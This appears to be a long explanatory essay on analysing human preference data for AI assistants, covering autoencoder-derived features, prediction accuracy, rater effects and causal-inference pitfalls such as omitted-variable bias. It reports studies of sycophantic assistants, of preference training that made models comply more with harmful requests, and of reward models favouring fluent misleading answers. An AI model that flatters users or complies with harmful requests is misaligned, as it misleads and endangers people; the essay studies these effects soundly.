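To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs drawn from the top 5% of its activations and writes a short description, such as "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing". It does this five times with different pairs. GPT-5-mini then tests each description on 300 further pairs in which the feature is active, labeling each pair +1, −1 or 0. The researchers correlate these labels with the activations and keep the description with the highest correlation. They drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

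This test is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, at which point the labels account for only 3% of the variation in the activations. The average correlation was 0.33. Even a perfect description couldn't reach 1, because the labels don't record how strongly a feature is active (for bell-shaped activations the maximum is about 0.8), and GPT-5-mini's mistakes lower the figure further. Allowing for both limits, many of the names probably still describe their features only loosely.

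A feature's name can be imprecise. The LMArena feature named "refuses user's request" is active in 16% of pairs, but when the researchers separately had a language model look for explicit refusals, it found them in only 8.8%. By that model's standard, then, at least 45% of the pairs in which the feature is active contain no explicit refusal. Movva and colleagues warn that a short description rarely captures everything that activates a feature, and they recommend reading pairs with weak as well as strong activations before drawing conclusions.

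*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* uses an easier test of 100 pairs per feature, all with large activations. A feature's name could pass this test and still fail for most pairs in which the feature is weakly active.

A readable name also doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found anything special. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the internal activity of neural networks, and compared fully trained ones with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

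Movva and colleagues ran a related check, although not with random features. They replaced the autoencoder with two simpler ways of getting 32 features from the embedding differences, and named and tested those features in the same way:

| Source of the 32 features | Average correlation | Features whose names passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 |
| The 32 embedding numbers that vary most | 0.20 | 12.7 |
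| Principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | 0.13 | 4.9 |

The autoencoder clearly helps, but more than a third of the raw embedding dimensions also got names that passed the test, which suggests the test is fairly easy to pass.

Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 of the features that predicted choices. By majority, they found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a "sniff test", which seems right because the questions were only about the descriptions. The ratings don't measure whether a description fits the pairs that activate its feature.

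They also repeated the procedure on hh-rlhf with a different embedding model, and again with a different random seed. Each time they matched every feature to the most similar one in the other run, and they judged the matches close. Some of their published examples match less closely than others. For instance, the nearest match for a feature about not giving instructions for a harmful or rude action is one about responding briefly and without detail. A different embedding model would probably produce the same broad themes, but it may not produce exactly the same list of features.

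### How well do the features predict choices?

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well models predicted which response won. AUC here is the chance that a model gives the first response a higher probability of winning in a random pair where it won than in a random pair where it lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The researchers compared a logistic regression on the 32 activations with one on all 1,536 embedding differences and with a reward model they fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset.

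| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| hh-rlhf | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

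On average, the features keep 84% of the embeddings' gain over guessing, so reducing 1,536 numbers to about four active ones loses fairly little predictive power. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a workshop paper that preceded the full study, similarly found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict across six datasets.

About two thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model arises before the autoencoder, when embeddings replace the text. The reward model processes the prompt and both responses word by word, while the embeddings summarise each response in advance, without using the prompt.

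Adding the prompt to the embeddings raised the average AUC by less than 0.01. Anything the prompt contributes equally to both embeddings cancels when they are subtracted, so the prompt can matter only by changing which qualities make a response good. When the researchers added terms for interactions between the prompt and the response, the AUC on hh-rlhf rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

The hh-rlhf result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few learned features explain most of raters' choices. If the model's scores are roughly bell-shaped, an AUC of 0.587 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%. The 2023 regression on GPT-4's answers to 24 questions reached 71.3% on pairs from the same dataset. The two tests used different pairs, but these were probably about equally hard, because the reward model's AUC of 0.789 corresponds to an accuracy of about 71.5%, close to the 72% that Sharma and colleagues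 quoted for theirs. A language model that reads both responses and answers specific questions about them evidently picks up a lot of information that the embeddings miss.

The AUC of 0.672 comes from the features' activations, not their names. The regression used the exact activation strength of all 32 features, including those whose names had failed the test. Someone who labelled each pair using only the list of names might get a lower AUC because the names are imprecise, or a higher one because a labelling model reads the actual text. Movva and colleagues don't report that figure, which an auditor would want.

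Better embeddings might not close the whole gap either, because some preferences may be hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts and real-world verdicts on them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers upvoted a story. They pooled named criteria from four discovery methods, including an earlier autoencoder method by Movva and colleagues, and compared how well these criteria and a model trained directly on the texts predicted the verdicts. The criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in fields such as journalism and law, but as little as 61% in the group that includes creative writing and peer review. The researchers allowed for useful criteria that their search might have missed, so missing criteria are unlikely to explain the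 difference. The texts weren't pairs of AI responses, so the percentages may not apply to preferences between those.

### Why the easy questions are missing

All these results exclude questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Movva and colleagues left these out because correctness may dominate raters' choices on them and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify such questions and kept the ambiguous cases. An appendix describes the filter as removing subjective pairs instead, but this must be a slip, given how many of the features concern advice, religion and opinions.

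The sentences "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" will have very similar embeddings, since both are short statements about Australian cities. The small difference between them comes from which city is named. If the sentences were about Australia's largest city instead, their embeddings would differ in much the same way, but Sydney would be correct. No fixed pattern in the embeddings could therefore stand for "more truthful" in both cases.

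The method therefore can't replace the truthfulness question in the 2023 study, even though GPT-4 probably answered it imperfectly. It also can't compare how much raters value accuracy and agreement, which was the point of studying sycophancy. More generally, the autoencoder learns whatever changes the embedding most. One wrong digit in a medical dose might decide a rater's choice but hardly change the embedding.

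### What raters rewarded

To connect the features with the raters' choices, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant that should be near zero because the researchers shuffled the responses. They rescale zⱼ and ℓ so that one unit is one standard deviation.

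The win-rate changes they report are the win rate minus the loss rate, with the difference in length held fixed. A change of −31 points for refusals means that a response with this feature wins about 34.5% of the time and loses 65.5%, not that its win rate falls from 50% to 19%. On the same scale, the largest effect in the 2023 study would be 12 points (56% against 44%) instead of 6.

The seven datasets are the four already described plus three more: Reddit comments compared by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) and the preference mixture for the open Tulu 3 models. Some of the larger or more telling effects are:

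| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change (points) | Active in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| hh-rlhf | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| hh-rlhf | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
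| PRISM | gives an informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | uses prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the strongest activations for the refusal feature and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate. The voters had chosen a sexual or otherwise unsafe response instead, so the refusal result does not seem to come mainly from annoyance at assistants that turn down harmless requests. A separate feature, the avoidance of sexual content, lost 14 points, even after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

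Other preference data has the same problem. According to Ai2, the non-profit lab behind the Olmo models, preference training made Olmo generally more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when a user presented them as fiction. The interpretability company Goodfire traced part of this increase in compliance to pairs in Dolci, the training data, in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a related method that compares how often autoencoder features are active on the preferred and rejected responses in Dolci. It then compares these differences with how the model's responses changed after training, which helps check whether the model learned them.

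The result for uncertainty on hh-rlhf needs careful interpretation because the feature mixes two behaviours. It would include both "I'm not sure, the evidence is mixed" and a confused reply that dodges an easy question. A rater could reasonably dislike only the second, but an assistant trained on these labels might learn to avoid both. Bai and colleagues' reward model scored an admission of ignorance far below a fluent but misleading answer, as if it had learned something similar.

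In PRISM, raters marked down both responses that refused to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points) and responses that asserted definitive opinions (−8). Movva and colleagues think these raters wanted the model to engage with the topic, but in a balanced way.

Each regression controls for length but not for the other features, so overlapping features can each reflect the same preference. On LMArena, "cautious, noncommittal framing" loses 21 points, and part of that loss probably reflects the same dislike of refusals. But the overlap is only partial, since 47 of the 50 features remained significant when the researchers put the ten strongest from each of five datasets into joint regressions.

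### The same feature in different datasets

Each dataset gets its own autoencoder, so features can't be matched across datasets by number. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues went back to feature labels. They chose 12 fairly general features and had GPT-5-mini label them in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets.

Several effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt on hh-rlhf. LMArena users liked an informal tone, while in PRISM the dislike of it was the largest of the 12 effects. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that stresses harms, but Community Alignment raters didn't. Random labelling errors rarely reverse an effect, so these reversals are probably real.

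Someone who laughs at a stranger's joke on Reddit may not want one from an assistant they have asked about abortion, so these results don't show that the people in the two datasets had different tastes. The effect sizes aren't strictly comparable either. The researchers used only the best- and worst-rated responses in each PRISM set, and only Reddit pairs in which the winning comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the loser. Both choices leave out close calls, which tends to make effects look larger.

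The learned features also depend on how developers generate the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about values, but their features differ considerably. PRISM sampled 21 language models independently, and its features largely concern style and whether the model engages at all, such as avoiding the phrase "As an AI" or answering only "yes". In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four responses to be deliberately diverse. Its features don't include refusals and instead concern content, such as luxury, traditional choices, technology or time management.

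A developer would learn almost nothing from Community Alignment about how people feel about refusals, and little from PRISM about luxury versus budget travel.

Asking the model for diverse values may also have created some of the preferences that Community Alignment seems to contain. Responses did better when they didn't emphasise community ties (+20 points), technology (+19) or economics (+14). As with sustainability, the model may have added these topics to answers where they weren't relevant.

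The number of significant features depends partly on dataset size, so it isn't a good way to compare datasets. In Community Alignment, 29 of 31 named features predicted the choice, compared with 7 of 22 on LMArena. Community Alignment is also the largest dataset in the study, and with enough pairs even an effect of a few points becomes significant.

### Does it find more than Inverse Constitutional AI?

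Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their autoencoder method with the top ten from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. With controls for length and the same method's other nine features, 43 of the 50 autoencoder features significantly predicted the choice, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When both methods' features were in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21.

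This count favors a varied list. Ten narrow features that don't overlap can all be significant even if each one matters little, whereas ten versions of "answers the question well" overlap so much that only a few remain significant. So the result shows that the autoencoder produces a less repetitive list, which is useful in an audit, but not that its list predicts choices better. Movva and colleagues don't report the AUC of the two lists, and they acknowledge that counting significant features isn't the only way to judge them.

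The content of the lists is more persuasive. On LMArena, Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preferences for unsafe responses and Markdown formatting, and produced general principles about creativity and clarity. A language model explaining one choice at a time will tend to give a respectable reason, and may not readily suggest that the voter wanted erotica.

PKU-SafeRLHF is the exception. The two methods tied at 8 features each when tested separately, but in the joint regression all 8 features from Inverse Constitutional AI remained, compared with 4 from the autoencoder. Several of the autoencoder's strongest features here are near duplicates, such as fulfilling a harmful request, fulfilling a harmful or unethical one, and giving advice on how to get away with wrongdoing. A few broad principles may describe a dataset just as well as the autoencoder's features when one issue dominates it.

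## Do the coefficients show what caused the choices?

Whether a person, a language model or an autoencoder supplies the features, the analysis ends with a regression on raters' choices, and a positive coefficient doesn't by itself show why raters chose as they did. "Raters chose this response *because* it agreed with them" is a causal claim. It means that the same rater would have been less likely to choose the response if it had agreed less and nothing else about the pair had changed. Each rater saw only one version of each pair, so the regression compares different pairs, and a causal reading requires assuming that those pairs are alike in every other way that matters.

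### Equal in what respects?

Sharma and colleagues report effects "all else equal", but the responses are equal only on the listed features, as judged by GPT-4. Two responses can score the same on 23 questions while only one of them has headings, refuses part of the request or gives a wrong dose. If one of those differences influences raters and tends to accompany agreement, the coefficient for agreement will include part of that difference's effect.

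For a linear regression, the misplaced credit has an exact formula, which Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise as the omitted variable's impact times its imbalance:

bias = γ × δ

The impact γ is how much the outcome differs per unit of the omitted feature when the measured features stay fixed. The imbalance δ is how much the omitted feature differs, on average, per unit of the feature under study. Suppose headings make raters 10 percentage points more likely to choose a response, and the headings label is 0.3 higher on average for each +1 in agreement. The bias is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so a true agreement effect of 3 points would be estimated as 6. There is no bias if raters don't care about headings, or if headings are equally common in agreeable and disagreeable responses.

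Logistic regression is slightly more complicated, because leaving out an important feature can shrink the other coefficients even when that feature is unrelated to the included ones. But it still matters how strongly the omitted feature affects choices (its impact) and how closely it is related to the included features (its imbalance).

### When the right feature is on the list but mislabelled

Listing the confounder isn't enough if the labelling model often gets it wrong. In the following invented dataset, raters care only about relevance:

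- The more relevant response wins 70% of the time.
- The more relevant response is also the more agreeable one in 80% of pairs.
- The labelling model always labels agreement correctly, but it gets 15% of the relevance labels backwards, independently of everything else.

An analyst fits a regression with both labels. The more agreeable response can have either relevance label:

| Relevance label of the more agreeable response | Share of pairs | Chance that it really is more relevant | Chance that it wins |
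|---|---|---|---|
| more relevant | 71% | 95.8% | 68.3% |
| less relevant | 29% | 41.4% | 46.6% |

The first row combines two groups of pairs. In the first group, which is 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of all pairs, the response is agreeable, relevant and correctly labelled. In the second, which is 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, it is agreeable, irrelevant and wrongly labelled. The first group therefore makes up 0.68 / 0.71 = 95.8% of the row. The response wins 70% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second, so its win rate across the row is 0.958 × 70% + 0.042 × 30% = 68.3%.

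In log-odds, the two win rates are 0.768 and −0.138. The coefficients have to satisfy

β(agreement) + β(relevance) = 0.768

β(agreement) − β(relevance) = −0.138

so agreement gets 0.315 and relevance gets 0.453. The regression therefore implies that agreement alone raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 57.8%, although no rater cares about it at all. The correct coefficients are 0 for agreement and 0.847 for relevance.

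This happens because agreement helps indicate which response is really more relevant when the relevance label is wrong. When the label marks the agreeable response as less relevant, there is a 41% chance that the label is mistaken. Random errors in a feature's labels shrink its own coefficient, as described earlier, and also shift some of its effect to correlated features. Collecting more pairs makes the estimate of the false coefficient more precise but doesn't correct it.

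If the analyst had left relevance out, agreement's coefficient would have been 0.490 (a win rate of 62%). Adding the imperfect label therefore removes only about a third of the false effect. More accurate labels remove more of it, but agreement's coefficient is still 0.243 (56%) when 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.144 (53.6%) when 5% are wrong.

The largest effect in the 2023 sycophancy study was also 56%, for matching the user's beliefs. A moderately inaccurate relevance label can easily produce an effect of this size, so the size is no evidence that the effect is real. The finding could still be true. Nobody has measured how often GPT-4 mislabelled relevance, or how often the more agreeable response was also the more relevant one. Other features in the regression, such as "informative", probably partly controlled for relevance. If agreeable responses were usually *less* relevant, the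 bias would run the other way and the true effect would be larger than 56%.

The same is true of some other published effects. In the invented dataset, a one-standard-deviation increase in agreement corresponds to a difference of about 7.4 percentage points. The citation effects that Hou and colleagues found are smaller, at 1.8 and −3.5 points. The researchers could count citations exactly, which avoids labelling errors in those features, but they controlled for content with an automatic measure of how little one response overlaps with the other. That measure corresponded to a difference of 4.2 points, and it doesn't measure whether the extra content is correct or useful.

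Some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found are harder to dismiss. They control only for length, so their effects should be compared with agreement's 62% win rate without a relevance label, which is +24 points on their scale of wins minus losses. Refusals lose 31 points on LMArena and prose loses 48 in Community Alignment, and both effects are larger than 24 points. A hidden confounder could still explain them, but it would have to matter more to raters than relevance does here, or correlate more strongly with the feature than relevance does with agreement.

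### Features that work through other features

Adding controls to a regression can hide a real effect. Suppose raters like examples only because examples make a response clearer. Adding an example makes the response clearer in 60% of cases and changes nothing in the rest, and the clearer response wins 65% of the time. The response with the example then wins 0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 50% = 59% of the time. If the regression also includes clarity, the coefficient for examples is zero, because examples affect the raters' choices only through clarity.

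Both answers are correct, but to different questions. A developer deciding whether an assistant should give more examples needs the 59%, because if they relied on the zero, they would wrongly leave examples out.

The 2023 list has several features that could work like this. If confident wording persuades raters, the coefficient for "authoritative" omits that part of its effect, because "persuasive" is also in the regression. The coefficient for "persuasive" has no such omission in this case, so adjacent bars in the chart may show different kinds of effect, one partial and one total. Epidemiologists call this the Table 2 fallacy, after a 2013 paper by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland.

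To decide which features to hold fixed, the analyst has to say which ones influence which, and the data can't settle that. The direction of influence is unclear even for agreement and relevance. A response that addresses what the user believes may seem more relevant for that reason. If so, agreement affects choices partly through relevance, and relevance isn't just a confounder.

### Why did sustainability lose 34 points?

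A coefficient can reflect a real cause of choices in one dataset without being good evidence of what the raters value. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were at a 34-point disadvantage, winning only about 33% of the time. That result alone does not show that these raters dislike environmentalism.

Movva and colleagues doubt this because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. That is fairly weak evidence, since many centrists don't want to hear about their carbon footprint. Their better evidence is that most of the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. For example, someone might ask for help planning a party, and one of the four responses would focus on compostable plates.

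The instruction to write four responses with diverse values probably produced many such answers. With some invented numbers, suppose sustainability is off-topic in 90% of pairs and wins 30% of those, and on-topic in the other 10%, where it wins 60%. The overall win rate is

0.90 × 30% + 0.10 × 60% = 33%

which matches the published figure. If another team collected only prompts where sustainability was on-topic, the same raters with the same tastes would produce an effect of +20 points.

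The emphasis on sustainability may well have caused the losses, in the sense that deleting it would have changed some of the choices. But it wouldn't necessarily cause losses elsewhere. A causal effect is always an effect in a particular set of prompts and responses, and this set was unusual.

The regression couldn't have shown this by itself, because it controlled only for length, not for relevance. Relevance clearly mattered, since direct, on-topic responses in the same dataset gained 36 points. A simple check would be to have a labelling model mark which prompts call for some mention of the environment, then estimate the effect separately for each group.

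Movva and colleagues worry that a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when a user asks how to insulate a house. They recommend sampling responses to protect against such associations. For this feature, that would mean adding pairs in which only the greener response answers the question.

### How strong would a hidden feature have to be?

Sharma and colleagues removed the listed features one at a time, which they call best practice for measuring sensitivity to unobserved factors. This test gives little evidence about hidden features that are unlike the listed ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a similar caution from the formal literature, that bias from measured variables need not indicate bias from unmeasured ones.

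Even for similar features, a stable coefficient isn't very reassuring, because features can stand in for each other. If we add a second relevance label to the invented dataset, also 15% wrong but with independent mistakes, agreement's coefficient falls to about 0.23, a win rate of 55.8%. Removing either relevance label raises agreement's win rate to 57.8%. An analyst who saw this two-point change would report that the effect is robust, when the true effect is zero.

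A formal sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden feature would have to be to explain away the effect. Cinelli and Hazlett give an example from a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace, which runs from 0 to 1. A sceptic might say that the injured lived nearer the village centre, and that their location explains the difference in their views. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.4 to explain the whole difference. A reader who knows the region can judge whether so large an effect is believable.

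Most hidden features don't have such convenient units, so Cinelli and Hazlett measure strength as a share of the variation that the measured features leave unexplained. A hidden feature has one share for the choice (R²_Y) and one for the feature under study (R²_D). The largest bias it can cause is

|bias| = standard error × √(df × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

where df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of pairs. The *robustness value* is the strength at which a hidden feature, equally strong on both counts, would reduce the estimate to zero. It needs only the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error):

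RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df

The method is for linear regressions. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that later work extends it to models with no fixed form, but an analyst can instead code the choices as 1 and 0 and fit a linear regression to them.

Doing so for the invented dataset, with one relevance label and 15,000 pairs, gives agreement an effect of 0.074 and a t-value of about 17. So f ≈ 0.142 and the robustness value is about 13%. A hidden feature that explains less than 13% of the remaining variation in both agreement and the choices can't account for the whole effect.

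In this case we know what the hidden feature is, namely true relevance. It explains 22% of the remaining variation in agreement but only 7% of the remaining variation in choices. Putting these into the formula gives

0.00428 × √(15,000 × 0.070 × 0.223 / 0.777) ≈ 0.074

which is the entire effect. An analyst who reasoned that nothing could explain 13% of such noisy choices would have been right about the choices and wrong about the conclusion, because the hidden feature made up for it on the other side.

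A larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation for an effect, but it doesn't make confounding any less likely. With 1.5 million pairs, the t-value would be about 174, but the robustness value would still be 13%.

The robustness value of a 6-point effect, the size of the largest one in 2023, depends on how often the two responses in a pair differ on the feature. If the label is unrelated to the other labels, the value is about 8% when the label is nonzero in half the pairs and about 4% when it is nonzero in a tenth of them. Both values are low enough that some unlisted feature, such as formatting, might plausibly reach them.

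Cinelli and Hazlett also suggest reporting an extreme scenario, in which the hidden feature explains *all* the remaining variation in the outcome. In the invented dataset, a hidden feature like this would erase the effect if it explained only 2% of the variation in agreement. This scenario is too pessimistic for preference data, because raters disagree with each other and no property of the text can explain all their choices.

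Judging whether a hidden feature of the required strength exists is the hard part. Cinelli and Hazlett show that informally comparing it with the measured features, for example by assuming that nothing omitted matters more than relevance, can mislead because the hidden feature also distorts the measured features' statistics. They derive a formal bound to replace this comparison. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that some older methods can give wrong answers when the measured variables are correlated with the omitted ones. In preference data they nearly always are, since a good response tends to be good in several ways at once.

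Few researchers run a formal sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett counted 64 papers in leading political science journals in 2017 that made causal claims without a randomised experiment, and only four included one. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) again lists the robustness value and the extreme scenario as recommended standard diagnostics. Computing them for a regression on feature labels takes one line of arithmetic per feature.

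### Changing the responses instead

Experiments avoid much of this guesswork. Sharma and colleagues ran one with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that chameleons change colour to match any background. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat popular falsehoods, and about 50 from a podcast about health myths. GPT-4 wrote most of the rest, and a researcher on the team checked them, though the researchers acknowledge that a few may be true.

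For each misconception, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote a paragraph refuting it and a paragraph defending it. Five crowdworkers chose between the two, making 1,330 comparisons in all. They tended to prefer the refutation, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

Every pair contains one response that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, so the researchers didn't need to estimate the effect of agreement from existing pairs. But the two responses differ in a lot besides agreement. The prompt for the defence asked for subtle deception, and the researchers picked the best of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model. They describe no such selection for the refutations. So the workers compared a highly optimised argument with an ordinary one. That suits a study of how people would cope with a very persuasive assistant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of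 agreement.

The workers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. Those who chose the defence did so because the argument convinced them or read better, not because it flattered them. In these pairs, the response that agrees with the misconception is always the false one, so the choices can't show whether people chose it because they like being agreed with or because they missed the error.

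The eight difficulty levels also need careful interpretation. They are based on Claude 2's estimates, which gave 76% of the misconceptions a probability below 1% of being true. If the levels are about equal in size, the first six differ by less than one percentage point, and only the last two contain claims that Claude 2 gave at least a 1% chance of being true.

A cleaner test of agreement would keep both responses the same and change what the user said. Raters would see the same two answers about chameleons, but the user would believe the myth in one version of the conversation and doubt it in the other. Any difference in the choices would then have to come from the user's stated belief. Ideally, the raters would be people who really hold the belief.

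Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used this trick for relevance, to check whether their crowdworkers were paying attention. They showed some responses with prompts they hadn't been written for. Workers rightly rated these responses as less relevant, but they also rated them as less *factual*, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Relevance therefore affected how workers judged accuracy, which looks like a halo effect. Human labels may carry this bias when they are used to correct a labelling model's labels.

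In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the responses by adding a hidden instruction to the prompt. It told the model to answer assertively, cautiously, in complex language, or as if talking to a child. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 responses from 1 to 5, marked the errors in them, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

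The cautious responses got the lowest quality scores. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. These results are much better evidence that confident wording affects raters' judgement than a coefficient for "authoritative", because the researchers chose the wording.

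It still isn't evidence about assertiveness alone, because the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and people dislike refusals for reasons unrelated to tone. Hosking and colleagues left out refusals when comparing error rates, and say that including them doesn't significantly change their conclusions. But the remaining cautious responses answer prompts that the model could handle even when told to sound unsure, so those prompts may be easier on average.

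Hosking and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and rated quality, but they say they can't easily tell whether assertive responses are better or whether good responses merely seem more assertive.

Rewriting an existing response keeps more of it constant. A language model can turn a blunt answer into a polite one, but it may also fix a typo or lose a detail. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. In an invented example, a polite response scores 5.0, a blunt rewrite of it scores 4.5, and a polite rewrite of the blunt version scores 5.5. The two opposite edits should cancel out, so the extra 0.5 must come from rewriting itself. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that politeness adds 0.5 to the score. Comparing the two rewrites, both of which the model produced, gives 1.0.

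The correction works only if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions. If making a response blunt removes useful detail and making it polite doesn't restore it, both rewrites lack that detail and the comparison is fair. But if the model adds reassuring detail whenever it writes politely, the measured effect of politeness still includes the effect of that detail. *RATE* applies the method to reward models, which can score thousands of rewrites cheaply. Researchers could also ask people which of the two rewrites they prefer, but paying them would cost more.

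An experiment that deliberately changed one feature would need about (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.06)² ≈ 540 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a 56% win rate at the usual 5% significance level. The 2023 regression used about 28 times as many pairs. The experiment would measure the effect of that one change, separate from the effects of other features that happened to occur with agreement in the regression data.

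Researchers can also test many features at once by assigning them at random, which marketing researchers and political scientists call a conjoint experiment. For each response, a computer would choose at random, and separately for each feature, whether to include agreement, headings, examples and so on, and a language model would write to that specification. The regression would then use these random choices in place of feature labels. Because the choices are independent, the assigned features would be uncorrelated on average. For example, responses meant to agree with the user would be no more likely than others to be assigned headings.

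Random assignment guarantees this for the instructions but not for the text. A model told to agree with a false claim may also write a vaguer answer, just as Hosking and colleagues' models refused more often when told to be cautious. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the instruction, including its side effects. This is the right quantity for a developer who plans to give an assistant that instruction. It is only an approximation for someone who wants to know whether raters like being agreed with, though a far better one than the coefficient.

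Even with randomisation, the result would depend on the prompts and on how often the other features occur. For example, randomising wouldn't have fixed the sustainability estimate if all the prompts had been about parties.

### Does it matter, if a model learns the feature anyway?

Movva and colleagues reply that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice. They are right about what a model can learn, because training rewards whatever predicts the label. A reward model that estimated relevance as poorly as the labelling model in the invented dataset, and had no other information, would fit the choices best by giving agreement a weight of 0.315. An assistant trained against it would then learn to agree with people, even though no rater wanted that.

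But agreement would not improve the predictions of a reward model that judged relevance perfectly. The false coefficient comes partly from the labelling model's mistakes, and a reward model's input is the text, not those labels. So a coefficient is only a warning about what a reward model might learn.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) provides some evidence on how often models use such associations. A language model proposes surface patterns as small programs, such as one that checks for the word "never". The method keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in each of two separate halves of the data. It then edits each pattern out of some examples, without changing the correct answer, and measures whether a trained classifier's prediction changes.

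They tested two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second) multiplied the odds of its label by 10, but neither classifier relied on it. On film reviews, the statistical tests again found strongly predictive words, but none of the 13 patterns they could test by editing affected the predictions.

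Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that editing a text to remove one pattern can also change its other properties. They also acknowledge that when several patterns occur together, the method usually removes them all at once, which can overstate the effect of each.

They also ran the method on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. Apologetic refusals were very strongly associated with the label in the safety section (an odds ratio of 161), and length and formatting were associated with rejected responses in another section. But this run stopped after the statistical stage because there was no trained model to test, so its results are the same kind of evidence as a coefficient. The film reviews show how little such an association can mean for a particular model. Even a complete run would have tested what a reward model relied on, not what influenced the people who supplied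 the labels.

Coefficients that only describe the data are enough for an audit. Someone can use them to decide which pairs to read before training, or to check whether two datasets will pull a model in opposite directions, without knowing why the raters chose as they did. They also support the 2023 paper's careful claim that the *data* somewhat incentivises matching the user's beliefs. They don't support claims about what people like, or predictions about how the same raters would judge different responses. A developer also can't learn from them what to fix. If raters enjoy flattery, better instructions or different raters might help. But if they chose relevant answers that happened to be agreeable, new instructions would change nothing, and the developer would need pairs in which the relevant answer disagrees with the user.

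Saying that raters' preferences make assistants sycophantic requires a further inference, from the labels to the assistant's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so they conclude that earlier training probably also contributed.

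## Do the features match raters' own reasons, and do raters differ?

Researchers can infer raters' reasons from their choices using a regression, or they can ask the raters. Psychologists have long compared the two with a method called policy capturing. A person judges many cases whose details vary, such as job applicants with different grades and experience, and the researcher uses a regression to estimate how much weight the person gave each detail. The researcher then compares these weights with the ones the person reports. Fitting a regression to feature labels is in effect policy capturing applied to a whole group of raters.

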